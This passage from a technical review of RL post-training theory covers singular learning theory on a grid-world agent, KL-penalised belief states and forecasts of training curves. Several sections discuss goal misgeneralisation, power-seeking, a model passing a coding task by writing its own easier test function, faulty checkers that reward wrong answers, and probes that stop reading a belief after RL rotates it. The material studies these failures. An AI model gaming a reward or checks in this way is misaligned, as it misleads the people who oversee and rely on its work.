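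The theory puts the threshold in the wrong place, though. With the mean LLC estimates, the posterior should skip phase 2 whenever the ratio is above 2.07, but phase 2 was common at the main setting, where the ratio is 2.7. The estimates may be off, since a phase 2 LLC below about 110 would reverse the prediction, and the standard deviation between runs was 47. Another possible explanation is that gradient descent, which moves in small steps, passes through policies that a posterior would jump over.

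The plateaus may have another explanation. A policy gradient can't reinforce a move that the agent never tries. In phase 2 the mouse almost never moves down or right, so it rarely finds cheese in those directions. Each success makes further successes more likely, so progress speeds up after the first few. This could produce a long plateau and then a sudden drop, however complex the two policies are. The rise in the LLC would then be a result of the mouse learning a more demanding rule, rather than part of the reason for the delay.

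The theory therefore describes the phases of training better than it predicts them. The team measured the LLC of each phase after training had reached it. To predict a phase with the formula, a researcher would need to know which policies were available, and how complex each was, before the agent had learned them.

### Misaligned policies as simpler policies

The team contrasts its picture with a common assumption about RL, that training refines early policies into later ones and that an imperfect agent just needs more of it. On the SLT view, an early policy can be a different algorithm altogether, and it can persist because it is simpler. The posterior prefers a worse policy as long as

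δλ > (n / log n) · δG

If training in the team's main example had ended at 2,000 steps, the mouse would have kept heading for the corner instead of seeking the cheese, as the designer intended. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training.

The inequality also shows why more training doesn't always correct a wrong policy. In the coin game δG was zero, so the simpler policy is favored with any amount of data. If even a few episodes separate the two goals, enough data will favor the right policy, but the rarer those episodes are, the smaller δG is and the longer the wrong policy lasts.

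Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not want, needs a different explanation. A policy that exploits a faulty reward has low regret under that reward, so more training makes RL more likely to produce it. The team therefore looks for the simplicity bias one step earlier, in the reward model, where Watanabe's original formula applies. If "longer answers are better" predicts the preferences about as well as a complex notion of quality, the reward model may learn the simple rule, and RL then amplifies it.

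The team extends the argument to power-seeking. For an agent trained in many environments, "acquire resources first" might be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each one, so the agent might keep that habit even where it reduces reward somewhat. The grid experiment doesn't test this claim, and supporting it would require LLC estimates for agents in much richer environments.

### Measuring what the policy doesn't show

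Four of the five researchers then studied the agents' internal structure in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026). They adapt the method that Baker and colleagues had used on a small language model. Instead of adding computer code to the training data, they consider what would happen if episodes began slightly more often from a particular arrangement of mouse and cheese. The susceptibility measures how this would change the complexity of one part of the network, such as a convolutional block. A large positive value suggests that the part is important for handling that arrangement.

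In the first two phases, mainly the arrangements with the cheese above or to the left of the mouse had large susceptibilities. During the transition to phase 3, arrangements with the cheese in other directions began to have noticeable susceptibilities too. Early in phase 3, the arrangements split into two clusters, which later merged as the susceptibilities shrank. Several measures of complexity fell together in this last period, although the policy barely changed.

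The more convincing evidence comes from interventions. Elliott and colleagues changed the training distribution and found that the arrangements that stood out in phase 1 help cause the later move from phase 2 to phase 3. They also added vectors to the network's activity to push the mouse off course, and found that it was harder, on average, to steer the mouse away from the directions identified by susceptibilities. Agents that skipped phase 2 also differed at the end of training from those that visited it, though the difference came from the timing of the transitions.

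As in pretraining, these measurements don't require gradient descent to behave like a posterior, but they depend on the same sampler as the LLC estimates and come from the same grid. Elliott and colleagues discuss an extension to RLHF but don't test it in this paper.

### The distance to language models

The mouse example lacks several features that define RL on a language model, including a pretrained starting point. A prior centred on the base model could in principle represent that starting point, but the formula leaves out the prior's contribution, which could easily matter more than λ log n in a short RL run.

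The mouse's training has no KL penalty either. Adding one would help in one respect, since the regret of the penalised objective J is exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

where π* is the policy that maximises J. This is a distance between probability distributions, which is familiar ground for SLT, and π* gives no possible answer a probability of zero. The difficulty is that the cost of a trajectory then depends on the probability that the current policy gives it, while the theorem assumes a cost that is the same for every policy. A new proof would have to deal with that.

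The estimates also require a lot of compute. To avoid unstable importance weights, the team generated new trajectories at every step of the sampler. One LLC estimate took five walks of 6,000 steps with 4,800 episodes per step, or 144 million episodes. This used about five hours of GPU time, compared with three hours to train a mouse from scratch. If each episode were an answer of 1,000 tokens, one estimate would need 144 billion tokens, so language models will need a method that uses less compute.

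One part of the problem has a more developed theory. Ferry, Monod and Yano (2026), in *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation*, work out the learning coefficient of a LoRA adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix:

W = W_pre + BA

Many pairs of B and A give the same product, so the number of trainable parameters overstates the adapter's complexity. For example, a rank-1 adapter on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 8,192 parameters. An ordinary model with that many parameters would have λ = 4,096. In the simplest case covered by the theory, the adapter has λ = 4,095.5 if the task needs a rank-1 change, but only 2,048 if the task needs no change.

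The frozen network also matters because it determines which changes to a layer affect the model's outputs on the data. If the layer's inputs never vary in some direction, or later layers ignore some of its outputs, changes in those directions have no effect. Ferry and colleagues combine the two influences in what they call a forward-backward covariance. For example, if the later layers responded to only 1,000 of the 4,096 outputs, the adapter's λ in the no-change case would fall from 2,048 to 500. In their experiments on small networks and transformers, this covariance differed strongly between layers. A layer could also have many directions in which changes have no effect, but none that are among the low-rank changes that matter for the adapter.

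A theory of post-training needs results like this one, which makes the complexity of what a model learns later depend on what it learned first. The result could also help explain why changes of the same rank can have a large effect in one layer and a small effect in another. But Ferry and colleagues assume that the network's outputs respond linearly to small changes in the weights, and their data have a likelihood, so the result applies to supervised fine-tuning. Extending it to RL with an adapter would require redoing the analysis in terms of regret, and the mouse experiment doesn't show how the two theories would combine.

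Work on language models trained with RL seems to have started. In July 2026, Timaeus's Hugging Face page listed a version of the billion-parameter Pythia-1B whose name indicates GRPO training on a sentiment task. The listing includes no results. Rewarding negative sentiment is about as simple as language model RL gets, but such a model would at least start from a pretrained network.

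## Computational mechanics applied to post-trained models

Elliott and colleagues had to prove a new free energy formula to extend singular learning theory to RL. Computational mechanics has an easier starting point, at least when training includes a KL penalty, because an exact formula then gives the best policy in terms of the reference policy. To act, a model therefore still needs some of what it needed for prediction.

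### What the KL penalty preserves

With a KL penalty of strength β, the policy that maximises the objective is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and the best policy as the posterior. RL with a penalty therefore has a probability distribution as its target, as pretraining does.

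Suppose a model has only three ways of answering 17 × 24. Solution A splits up the 24 and gets 408, solution B splits up the 17 and also gets 408, and solution C contains an arithmetic error and gets 398. The reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

| | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 48.3% | 16.1% | 35.6% |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 75.0% | 25.0% | 0.007% |
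| Best policies, β = 0 | any share | the rest | 0% |

At every positive β, probability moves from the wrong solution to the correct ones, but A stays three times as likely as B. The logarithm of their odds shows why:

log [π*(A)/π*(B)] = log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + (r(A) − r(B))/β

When the two rewards are equal, the last term is zero, leaving only the reference odds. Lowering β therefore doesn't make a correct but rare answer more likely relative to an equally rewarded common one, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. This holds only for exact ties, which pass-or-fail rewards routinely produce. If a small bonus for brevity raised B's reward from 1 to 1.01, then with β = 0.001 its odds relative to A would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

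The penalty matters for computational mechanics because it affects what the model must remember. If the base model's preference for A over B depended on its belief about something earlier in the text, the best policy's preference also depends on that belief, even though the reward does not. The model therefore has to keep using the belief to match the best policy.

At β = 0 that reason disappears, so always choosing A, always choosing B and any mixture of the two are equally good. The training algorithm then determines the mixture. The proof by Shenfeld and colleagues in *RL's Razor* would imply a 75–25 split here, but its assumptions don't generally hold for neural networks. The best policy does approach that split as β shrinks towards zero, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the limit favours the best-rewarded answers that the reference policy supports.

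The recipes without a penalty include *DAPO* (2025), which is widely used, and *UloRL* (2025), which follows it. The reason for omitting the penalty can be practical. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference model didn't both fit in the memory of two H100 chips.

Even with a penalty, a trained network may miss the ideal policy. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that raising β kept the model's answers close to those of the reference policy, but did much less to stop the model from dropping other answers that the reference policy favoured. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that choose each token based only on the previous one could not represent the ideal policy. With a weak penalty, they learned to produce almost only valid outputs but lost nearly all their variety, whichever of eight base models they started from. The formula describes the target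 of training, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks reach it and what happens to their belief states during training.

### A reward that ignores half of the hidden state

*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) runs such experiments in artificial worlds where the correct belief state is known at every step. The main world has six symbols, which we can call A, a, B, b, C and c. One hidden variable, with three values, governs the letter. It keeps its value with probability 90% at each step and produces the matching letter 85% of the time. A second hidden variable, also with three values, governs the case. One value gives capitals 95% of the time, another gives small letters 95% of the time, and the third gives each half the time.

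When a query marker occasionally appears, the model must choose a symbol. It earns a reward of 1 if the letter matches the hidden letter variable, whether it is uppercase or lowercase. After a run of capitals, the base model might assign a probability of 60% to "A" and 20% to "a". Both choices earn the same reward, like the two correct solutions of 17 × 24, so with a KL penalty the best policy keeps the base model's 3-to-1 odds between them. To do that, it must keep tracking case.

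Some differences in belief about the case don't even affect the prediction of the next symbol. An observer who is sure of the third value and one who is evenly split between the first two both put the chance of a capital at 50%. After seeing one capital, the first observer still puts the chance of another at 50%, while the second puts it at 81%. Li and colleagues track such differences separately because training doesn't favor preserving them, even with the KL penalty.

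The team pretrained four-layer transformers until their predictions were nearly optimal, then gave them 5,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning or RL. Afterwards they measured the belief about the case in three ways and compared each result with the base model's. The first was how well a linear map could recover the belief from the network's activity, which shows whether the network still represents it. The second was how much the policy changed when the team replaced each history with one that had the same letters but different cases, which shows whether the network's decisions still use the belief. The third was the belief's share of the variance in the network's activity.

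Li and colleagues call a belief erased if it is no longer recoverable, rerouted if it is recoverable but decisions no longer depend on it, and rescaled if the network still represents and uses it but with a smaller share of the variance.

A signal can lose variance without losing any information, although researchers often treat the two losses as the same. If one layer multiplies its signal for the case by 0.1 and the next layer multiplies it by 10, the variance of the signal between them falls by a factor of 100, but the network still computes the same function. When the team made a change of this kind in a trained network, the belief's share of the variance changed by a factor of 20 to 100, while the other two measurements stayed the same.

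### What happened to the unrewarded belief

The table gives the results for transformers in the main world, where 1 means no change from the base model.

| Training | Represented: visible part | Represented: invisible part | Used | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, β = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| RL, β = 0.04 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.13–0.18 |
| RL, β = 0 | 0.97 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.53–0.67 | 0.07–0.10 |
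| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.96–0.98 | 0.59–0.75 | 0.15–0.22 | 0.03–0.13 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, long run with weight decay | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

Supervised fine-tuning was the clearest case of rerouting. Afterward, the visible part of the belief was still 98% as recoverable as before, but the model's decisions depended on it only 15% as much. The model trained by RL with β = 1 reached nearly the same reward, and its decisions still depended fully on the belief. A safety researcher who only looked for the belief in the network's activity would have found it in both models and missed this difference.

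The low figure is partly due to the study's design. Li and colleagues took their training labels from a demonstrator who knew the right letter and ignored the case in the history, so a model that copies those labels learns to ignore it too. If the demonstrator had followed the case, fine-tuning would presumably have kept the belief in use. The result depends on whether the choice between equally good answers is determined by the base model, through the KL penalty, or by whoever wrote the data.

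When RL had no penalty, the training dynamics determined that choice. The small transformers settled on one case for each letter and chose it almost regardless of the history, typically with odds of about 100 to 1 or more. The use score of 0.53 to 0.67 understates this change because it is based on log probabilities, so it includes differences too small to affect what the model usually picks.

The collapse happens because all histories share the same weights. An update that makes a capital A more likely after one history also makes it slightly more likely after others. A small initial imbalance between capital A and lowercase a can therefore grow, and it grows while the model is still learning to earn the reward. When the team trained only the last layer, which can't alter the shared representation, there was no collapse within 5,000 steps.

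Li and colleagues repeated the RL without a penalty 48 times, using eight random seeds for each combination of three base models and two methods of computing the gradient, and every run collapsed. For 17 of the 18 combinations of base model, letter and method, all eight seeds settled on the same case. But that case matched the base model's average preference in only five of the nine combinations of model and letter. The base model's internal representation had nearly always determined the outcome before RL began, in a way that its average preferences did not reveal. A theory of what RL does in such a setting would need to account for what the model learned in pretraining.

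GRPO kept the reference odds only when β was above a threshold somewhere between 0.003 and 0.02. According to Li and colleagues, two earlier DeepSeek recipes used β values of 0.04 and 0.001, one above this range and one below it. The threshold may well be different for language models, since these networks make a single choice among six symbols, while a language model's answer can run to thousands of tokens.

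The team erased the invisible part only after applying strong weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step unless training counteracts this, for 50,000 steps. Under supervised fine-tuning, the recoverable share of the invisible part fell to 0.69 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 30,000 and 0.001 at the end. With the same weight decay and a KL penalty, the model kept 0.64 of it and nearly all of the visible part. So in these experiments, a reward that doesn't depend on a belief wasn't enough to erase it. The belief disappeared only when weight decay wore it away and neither the KL penalty nor next-token prediction preserved it.

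### Beliefs that are present but hard to reach

Linear maps can recover beliefs that would be of little practical use. Li and colleagues froze each post-trained transformer and trained a new output layer on a task that depended on the case. The new layer learned the task in 154 to 244 steps on the base model and in 233 to 432 steps after RL with a penalty. After RL without a penalty, it either took 943 to 1,932 steps or had not learned the task after 2,000. After supervised fine-tuning, it never learned the task within 2,000 steps. The belief was still present, but it accounted for so little of the variance that the new layer was slow to learn to use it.

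RL can change how a model represents a belief, even one that the model still uses. After RL with β = 0.04, the directions that carried the belief about the case had rotated by 20 to 77 degrees. A linear map fitted to the base model no longer recovered the belief, but a newly fitted map did. A developer who trained a monitor on the base model and did not update it after RL could therefore wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented information it was still acting on.

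The team also tested recurrent networks, which carry a summary from one token to the next and can't look back at the text as a transformer can. After supervised fine-tuning, these networks still held about half of the invisible part of the belief, but used it only 1% as much as before when predicting later tokens, so the rerouting had also affected how they update beliefs.

The recurrent networks did keep using an unrewarded belief, under every training method, in a world where it helped them earn later rewards. For example, suppose one hidden bit determines the reward, and the model sees only whether that bit equals a second one. The reward never depends on the second bit, but the model needs to know it to work out the first from its next observation. The result is encouraging for agents, whose current beliefs often matter only for what they will learn later. Transformers are under less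 pressure to carry such a belief forward, because they can recompute it from the text when they need it.

### The same questions in language models

To see whether language models behave like this, Li and colleagues first compared the base and post-trained versions of three Qwen models with up to 4 billion parameters. They used the method of Balcells and colleagues, in which a language model reads a long string generated by an unfamiliar hidden Markov model. Post-training changed the R² of the best fit between the models' activity and the correct belief state by at most 0.05. For the invisible part, the change was at most 0.06, apart from three exceptions in the smallest model. The effective number of dimensions in the later half of the network fell by 12 to 19%, so by that measure post-training compressed the representations, but it did not remove the belief states.

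The comparison can't isolate the effect of RL, because the developer chose the post-training and the researchers saw only the result. So the researchers also ran GRPO themselves on two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model read a string of letters from the main world and then chose the next letter. The reward depended only on the class of the chosen letter.

With β of at least 0.3, the odds between equally rewarded letters moved away from the base model's at first but returned within 1,000 steps. With β = 0.04, the odds overshot six- to ninefold on a logarithmic scale, and took between 4,000 and 10,000 steps to return in the run that the team continued. A short run with a weak penalty could therefore look much like one with no penalty.

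Without a penalty, the log-odds grew ten to twenty times. Tenfold growth turns odds of 3 to 1 into 59,049 to 1. The language models became almost certain of whichever letter the base model had slightly preferred after each history. None collapsed onto a single letter regardless of the history, as the small transformers had. The belief that the reward ignored came to affect their decisions far more than before. If this also happens on ordinary tasks, RL without a penalty could turn a faint tendency of the base model into a strong one, even though no reward favoured it.

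Li and colleagues don't know why the two kinds of model changed in opposite directions, though they ruled out the number of trainable parameters and the length of training as causes. Until someone finds the cause, the small worlds are a good guide to what the KL penalty preserves but not to what replaces it.

The experiments support the idea that post-training leaves most of the belief geometry from pretraining in place. They also show that finding this geometry in a post-trained model is little evidence that the model's decisions depend on it. But the experiments only covered one-step decisions, in which the chosen symbol never enters the text the model reads next and doesn't influence the hidden state. The theory needs a broader framework for models whose choices affect their later input or the hidden state.

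### Transducers and the choice of what to model

A hidden Markov model produces symbols without any input. A transducer is the same kind of machine with an input at each step, and the probabilities

Pr(output y, next state r′ | input x, current state r)

describe it completely. For an environment, the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are what the agent observes. For an agent, it is the other way round.

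Suppose the factory inspector from the first section can order a repair, after which a worn machine stays worn only 10% of the time. After one faulty item, the inspector believes with probability 62.5% that the machine was worn. Without a repair, the probability that it will be worn for the next item is 47.5%, as before. With a repair, it is 0.625 × 0.10 + 0.375 × 0.10 = 10%. The chance that the next item is faulty is 29% without a repair and 14% with one. The inspector has seen the same faulty item in both cases, so a correct belief has to depend on the action as well as the observation.

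An agent that knows the rules of its environment needs only this belief from its past to act optimally. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) applies this standard result to language models. The smallest possible summary of the past puts two histories in the same state whenever they lead to the same predictions for every sequence of future actions. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows that the resulting machine, the ε-transducer, is the unique minimal world model that an agent could compute as it goes along.

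The phrase "every sequence of actions" is a problem because a real agent takes only some of them. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that a network inside an agent might model. It might model the environment by predicting observations from actions, the agent by predicting actions from observations, or the joint system by predicting the whole exchange between them as it actually unfolds. Each model has its own minimal set of states, so a researcher looking for an agent's belief geometry has to choose which of the three to look for.

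Their example is a hidden coin. The agent can toss it again or leave it alone, and after either action it gets an unreliable reading of the coin. If a reading is right 80% of the time, one reading of heads gives an 80% belief that the coin is heads, two give 94% and three give 98.5%. An agent that could leave the coin alone forever would need infinitely many belief states. Now suppose that the agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice. The exchange between agent and coin then has only five states, and so does the part of the environment model that the agent's behaviour uses. A network trained on that agent's experience could model it perfectly with five states and still be unable to interpret a fourth reading of the same toss.

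### Watching agents interact

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested part of this framework on trained networks. They connected two transducers in a loop, so that each one's output was the other's input, and trained a transformer to predict the combined stream. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues had already found that transformers keep separate beliefs about independent processes, but here the two processes constantly influenced each other.

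Separate beliefs about the two agents are still enough. Everything that passes between the agents appears in the stream, and once an observer knows what one agent received and sent, knowing the other agent's memory adds no information about the first agent's memory. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the beliefs about the two agents start out independent, they stay independent. In the trained transformer, a linear map recovered the belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence, the predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. This kind of steering did not work for some other processes.

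The gap between the number of dimensions needed for joint and separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of agents. In a version of the game of telephone, where each agent passed its output to the next, a joint belief over N agents needs up to 9^N − 1 dimensions and separate beliefs need at most 8N. With five agents, those limits are 59,048 and 40. Most of the joint belief's dimensions carry little variance. To cover 95% of the variance, joint beliefs would have needed 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents. The transformer's activity stayed within one dimension of the much smaller number needed for separate beliefs.

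Hiding part of the exchange removes this advantage. In another experiment, an observer who saw both agents' outputs needed 8 dimensions, while one who missed some outputs needed about 22. In all ten comparisons, transformers trained on the incomplete streams used more dimensions than those trained on the complete ones, averaging 27 against 16. This could be a problem for language-model agents, which often see only part of what the people and programs they work with do.

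Researchers should also be careful about what they infer from separate beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams can be described as two agents in a loop, so the description alone is no evidence that there are two agents. The description is informative only when the two parts are much simpler than the whole.

The transformer in these experiments learned by predicting the next token, and its predictions didn't affect either agent. The same is true of the model in *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which learned from records of poker games. Such work extends the pretraining results to data about agents, which is useful because human text is full of people responding to one another. It doesn't show what happens to a model that learns from reward.

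### Belief states from reward alone

An older result in neuroscience comes closer. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained small recurrent networks from random weights only to predict future reward. The tasks came from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one task, the drink was omitted on 10% of trials without any signal.

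An ideal observer of that task has to become more doubtful as time passes. Just after the odour, the chance that no drink is coming is 10%. By the time half of all drinks would have arrived, it is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45) = 18%, and when only 5% of them are still to come, it is 69%. The networks received no instruction to compute such beliefs. They learned by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction of future reward according to

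δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V is the predicted value of future rewards and γ is the discount factor. If V rises from 0.50 to 0.60 without any reward and γ is 0.93, then δ is 0.058, so the earlier prediction was slightly too low.

After training, a linear map from the activity of 50-unit networks accounted for 61% of the variance in the correct beliefs in one task and 67% in the other, up from 38% and 41% before training. Linear fits need to be read with caution, because even a random network's activity reflects its recent inputs, and a flexible enough readout can use that. The time the activity took to settle was better evidence. In every trained network, activity took longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, as the correct beliefs do, and the untrained networks did not show this pattern.

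Training on reward was therefore enough to produce something like belief states, but predicting reward did not require them. Networks with only two units predicted reward accurately, even though the correct beliefs had 25 components, and their internal states resembled those beliefs much less. Larger networks seem to have learned more than they needed to predict reward.

The word "reinforcement" in the title could also mislead, because the networks learned to predict reward but never chose actions, and no action could have changed what happened next in the tasks. Hennig and colleagues selected such tasks because they make the correct beliefs easy to calculate. They suggest that an agent whose policy explores only a small part of its environment may not form beliefs about the rest.

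### What is missing when actions shape the data

No experiment has yet combined training a network with RL, letting its actions change its next inputs, and comparing its activity with the correct belief states throughout. Baltieri and colleagues leave the application to trained models for future work, and Li and colleagues do the same with multi-step tasks.

One difficulty is that the pattern to look for changes with the policy. With the numbers above, an inspector who learns to order a free repair after every item always assigns a 10% probability to the machine being worn, so the line of possible beliefs shrinks to a point. If a researcher finds no varying belief in this agent's activity, RL may have erased the ability to track the machine's condition, or the ability may be intact but never needed under the agent's policy. An agent that had lost the ability and one that had kept it would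 behave the same way until the repairs ran out.

Li and colleagues' stress test suggests that an ability could survive a long time without reward. But their network kept receiving histories in which the belief varied, so the finding may not apply to an agent that has stopped producing such histories. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to place the trained agent in situations it no longer creates for itself, and the result might depend on how unfamiliar those situations were.

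The formula for the KL penalty also becomes less simple when a language model writes a solution token by token. The formula applies to complete solutions, so two equally likely opening moves may not stay equally likely. Suppose the reference policy chooses each opening half of the time, and goes on to succeed 80% of the time after the first and 20% after the second. With β = 1, the best policy chooses the first 1.8 times as often as the second, and this ratio approaches 4 as β approaches zero. If the environment also responds at random, the formula no longer holds even for complete trajectories, because the policy can't change the odds of those responses. RL is then guaranteed to preserve a distinction only if it makes no difference to any future reward or penalty, which depends on how the agent will behave later.

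Researchers don't know the hidden states of a codebase or a customer, just as they don't know those behind ordinary English. But they could use RL to train a pretrained language model in an artificial environment whose hidden states are known. Li and colleagues have already done this for a single decision.

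## What a first successful result would have to show

The mouse's actions shaped its data, but it had no pretrained model. The language models that Li and colleagues trained made only one decision each. A developer couldn't use either result to predict what a training run is about to produce. The field has no agreed standard for when a theory of RL has succeeded, so this report proposes its own six tests below, based on gaps in the results so far. Other researchers might weigh them differently.

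### Six tests

A successful result should predict something about a training run before it starts, and the prediction has to be specific enough that the run could prove it wrong. Researchers can fit almost any smooth learning curve afterwards with three adjustable numbers, so a good fit to a finished run is weak evidence.

A first successful result should concern a pretrained language model. In the small transformers that Li and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, pretraining nearly always determined which symbol RL would settle on. A theory tested only on networks that start from random weights could miss what determines the outcome.

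The result should cover a setting where the model's actions affect its later inputs over several steps, as they do for agents. The mathematics is harder in this setting because the exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty no longer holds when the environment responds randomly.

The result should beat simple measures. Developers already log the reward, the entropy of the model's outputs (how varied they are) and the KL divergence from the reference policy, all of which take almost no extra compute. An LLC estimate can take more compute than the training run, so it has to provide information that these measures don't.

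A first successful result should detect or prevent a safety-relevant change that the reward curve hides. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how much the curve can hide. In its GRPO runs with a faulty checker, the share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

Finally, the result should hold across algorithms and random seeds. Two runs of the same recipe can find an exploit at very different times, so a forecast may match one run by chance.

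### Forecasts of the reward curve

Developers can already forecast some features of RL without either theory. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the pass rate R after an amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. The curve is fitted to pass rates on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, measured every 100 training steps. The team usually leaves out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because they make the fit less stable.

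The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The run stayed close to the extended curve. The method also worked on a larger model, with a fit extended from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours. Across three runs of the same recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by about 0.02.

Predicting the pass rate after doubling the compute is fairly easy once a run has begun to level off. Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.61, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The curve reaches 0.582 at 50,000 GPU-hours and 0.595 at 100,000, so someone who predicted no change between them would be wrong by only 0.013. The curves are more useful for comparing recipes, because a method that looks better early on can have a lower ceiling.

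Shen and colleagues point out that estimating that ceiling from a short run is difficult because the curve has not yet begun to flatten. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) took the first 200 steps of two runs and fitted two laws to each, an S-shaped curve and one that rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. The two laws diverged only when extended past those steps. The mathematics run then followed the steady law more closely, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-shaped law predicted. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning benchmarks than for mathematics.

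Other attempts have had mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) tests its laws at 10 to 100 times the compute used to fit them, but argues that such laws don't exist for arbitrary RL environments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests how well language models forecast training curves. On RL rewards, the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method scored 0.13. The forecasters could not reliably identify failing runs in advance.

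Khatri and colleagues' method and Cai and colleagues' extrapolation of rank-1 weight changes both need data from the early part of a run to predict the rest. Khatri and colleagues leave agents and multi-turn RL to future work. Their curve also doesn't show how a model earns its reward, so a model that learned to fool the checker could produce the same curve as one that learned mathematics.

### A spring and a kernel

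Two other accounts from 2026 try to explain the course of training. In Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, the average reward behaves like a weight on a spring:

M ë + C ė + K e = noise

Here e is the distance between the current reward and its final level, ė is the rate at which e changes, and ë is the rate at which ė changes. The optimiser's momentum contributes to the inertia M. The stiffness K pulls the reward towards its final level. The damping C falls when an outdated copy of the policy generates the training answers. The inputs are the training settings and one stiffness value, which the researchers measure early in a run.

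The model predicts a slow start, a rapid rise and a plateau. It also predicts that a larger GRPO group will reduce the noise without changing the average curve, and that training will become unstable if

K · η · s > 1 − μ

where η is the learning rate, μ is the momentum and s is the number of steps between updates of the copy that generates answers. With K = 0.12, η = 0.30 and μ = 0.80, the limit is 5.6 steps.

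Ghosh and colleagues tested this limit only in a toy problem with one prompt and eight possible answers. The formula predicted the boundary well when the learning rate was small. Past the boundary, the reward oscillated but never diverged, although the linear equation implies that it would.

They also trained three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using two group sizes and two random seeds. The predicted shape accounted for at least 91% of the variance in training reward, but they had fitted three numbers to each curve after the run finished. By their model's formulas, these runs should be heavily damped, which would make the slow start very short, but the fitted curve assumes borderline damping, where the slow start lasts much longer. The good fit is therefore little evidence that momentum causes the slow start.

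They test for reward hacking by measuring whether the held-out reward approaches its plateau as quickly as the training reward. This can reveal overfitting but could miss a faulty checker. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker also accepted more and more answers to the test problems, so both rewards could rise together while correctness collapsed.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, asks how rewarding one answer changes the model's other answers. For one small training step, the change in the log probabilities of the next token in context x is approximately

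η · average of (reward × similarity of x to the training context × push towards the sampled token)

The similarity measure is called a neural tangent kernel. One part compares the features the network computes just before its final layer, and the other compares the gradients of those features, which describe how they respond to changes in the weights. The inputs are these features and gradients at the current step, together with the sampled answers and their rewards.

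The features are rather alike everywhere, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). If no pair of features has a negative similarity, the first part of the kernel raises the rewarded token more than any other token in every context. Rewarding an answer that begins with "Certainly" would then make "Certainly" more likely to open answers to unrelated prompts, and the model would become more confident and less varied.

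Experiments with GRPO on Pythia-2.8B fit this account. The entropy of the first token and the variety of the answers both fell throughout training. Training the final layer first, as the analysis suggested, made the reward rise faster in three runs once ordinary RL began. But the formula covers one small step, and the kernel changes as the network learns. The account doesn't predict which behaviour will take over or when.

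### Forecasts of reward hacking

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the closest existing match to a successful result, though it uses neither SLT nor computational mechanics. It forecasts when a model will begin to exploit a flawed reward during training, without running that training. It defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks.

In the main test, a model solves programming problems and can get full reward by writing its own, easier test function. The simulator tracks three probabilities for each problem: that the model's answer is correct, a hack, or something else. At each simulated step, it draws answers using these probabilities and then updates the probabilities. It learns the size of the updates from earlier runs, including how much a rewarded hack on one problem makes hacks more likely on others.

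Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the median onset for eight training recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and the predicted ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Predicting the median of five real runs from five other runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because onsets vary so much between seeds. Both methods had zero error for one recipe, probably because no run reached the threshold and all were recorded at the last step. Without that recipe, the simulator's error is 12.9%.

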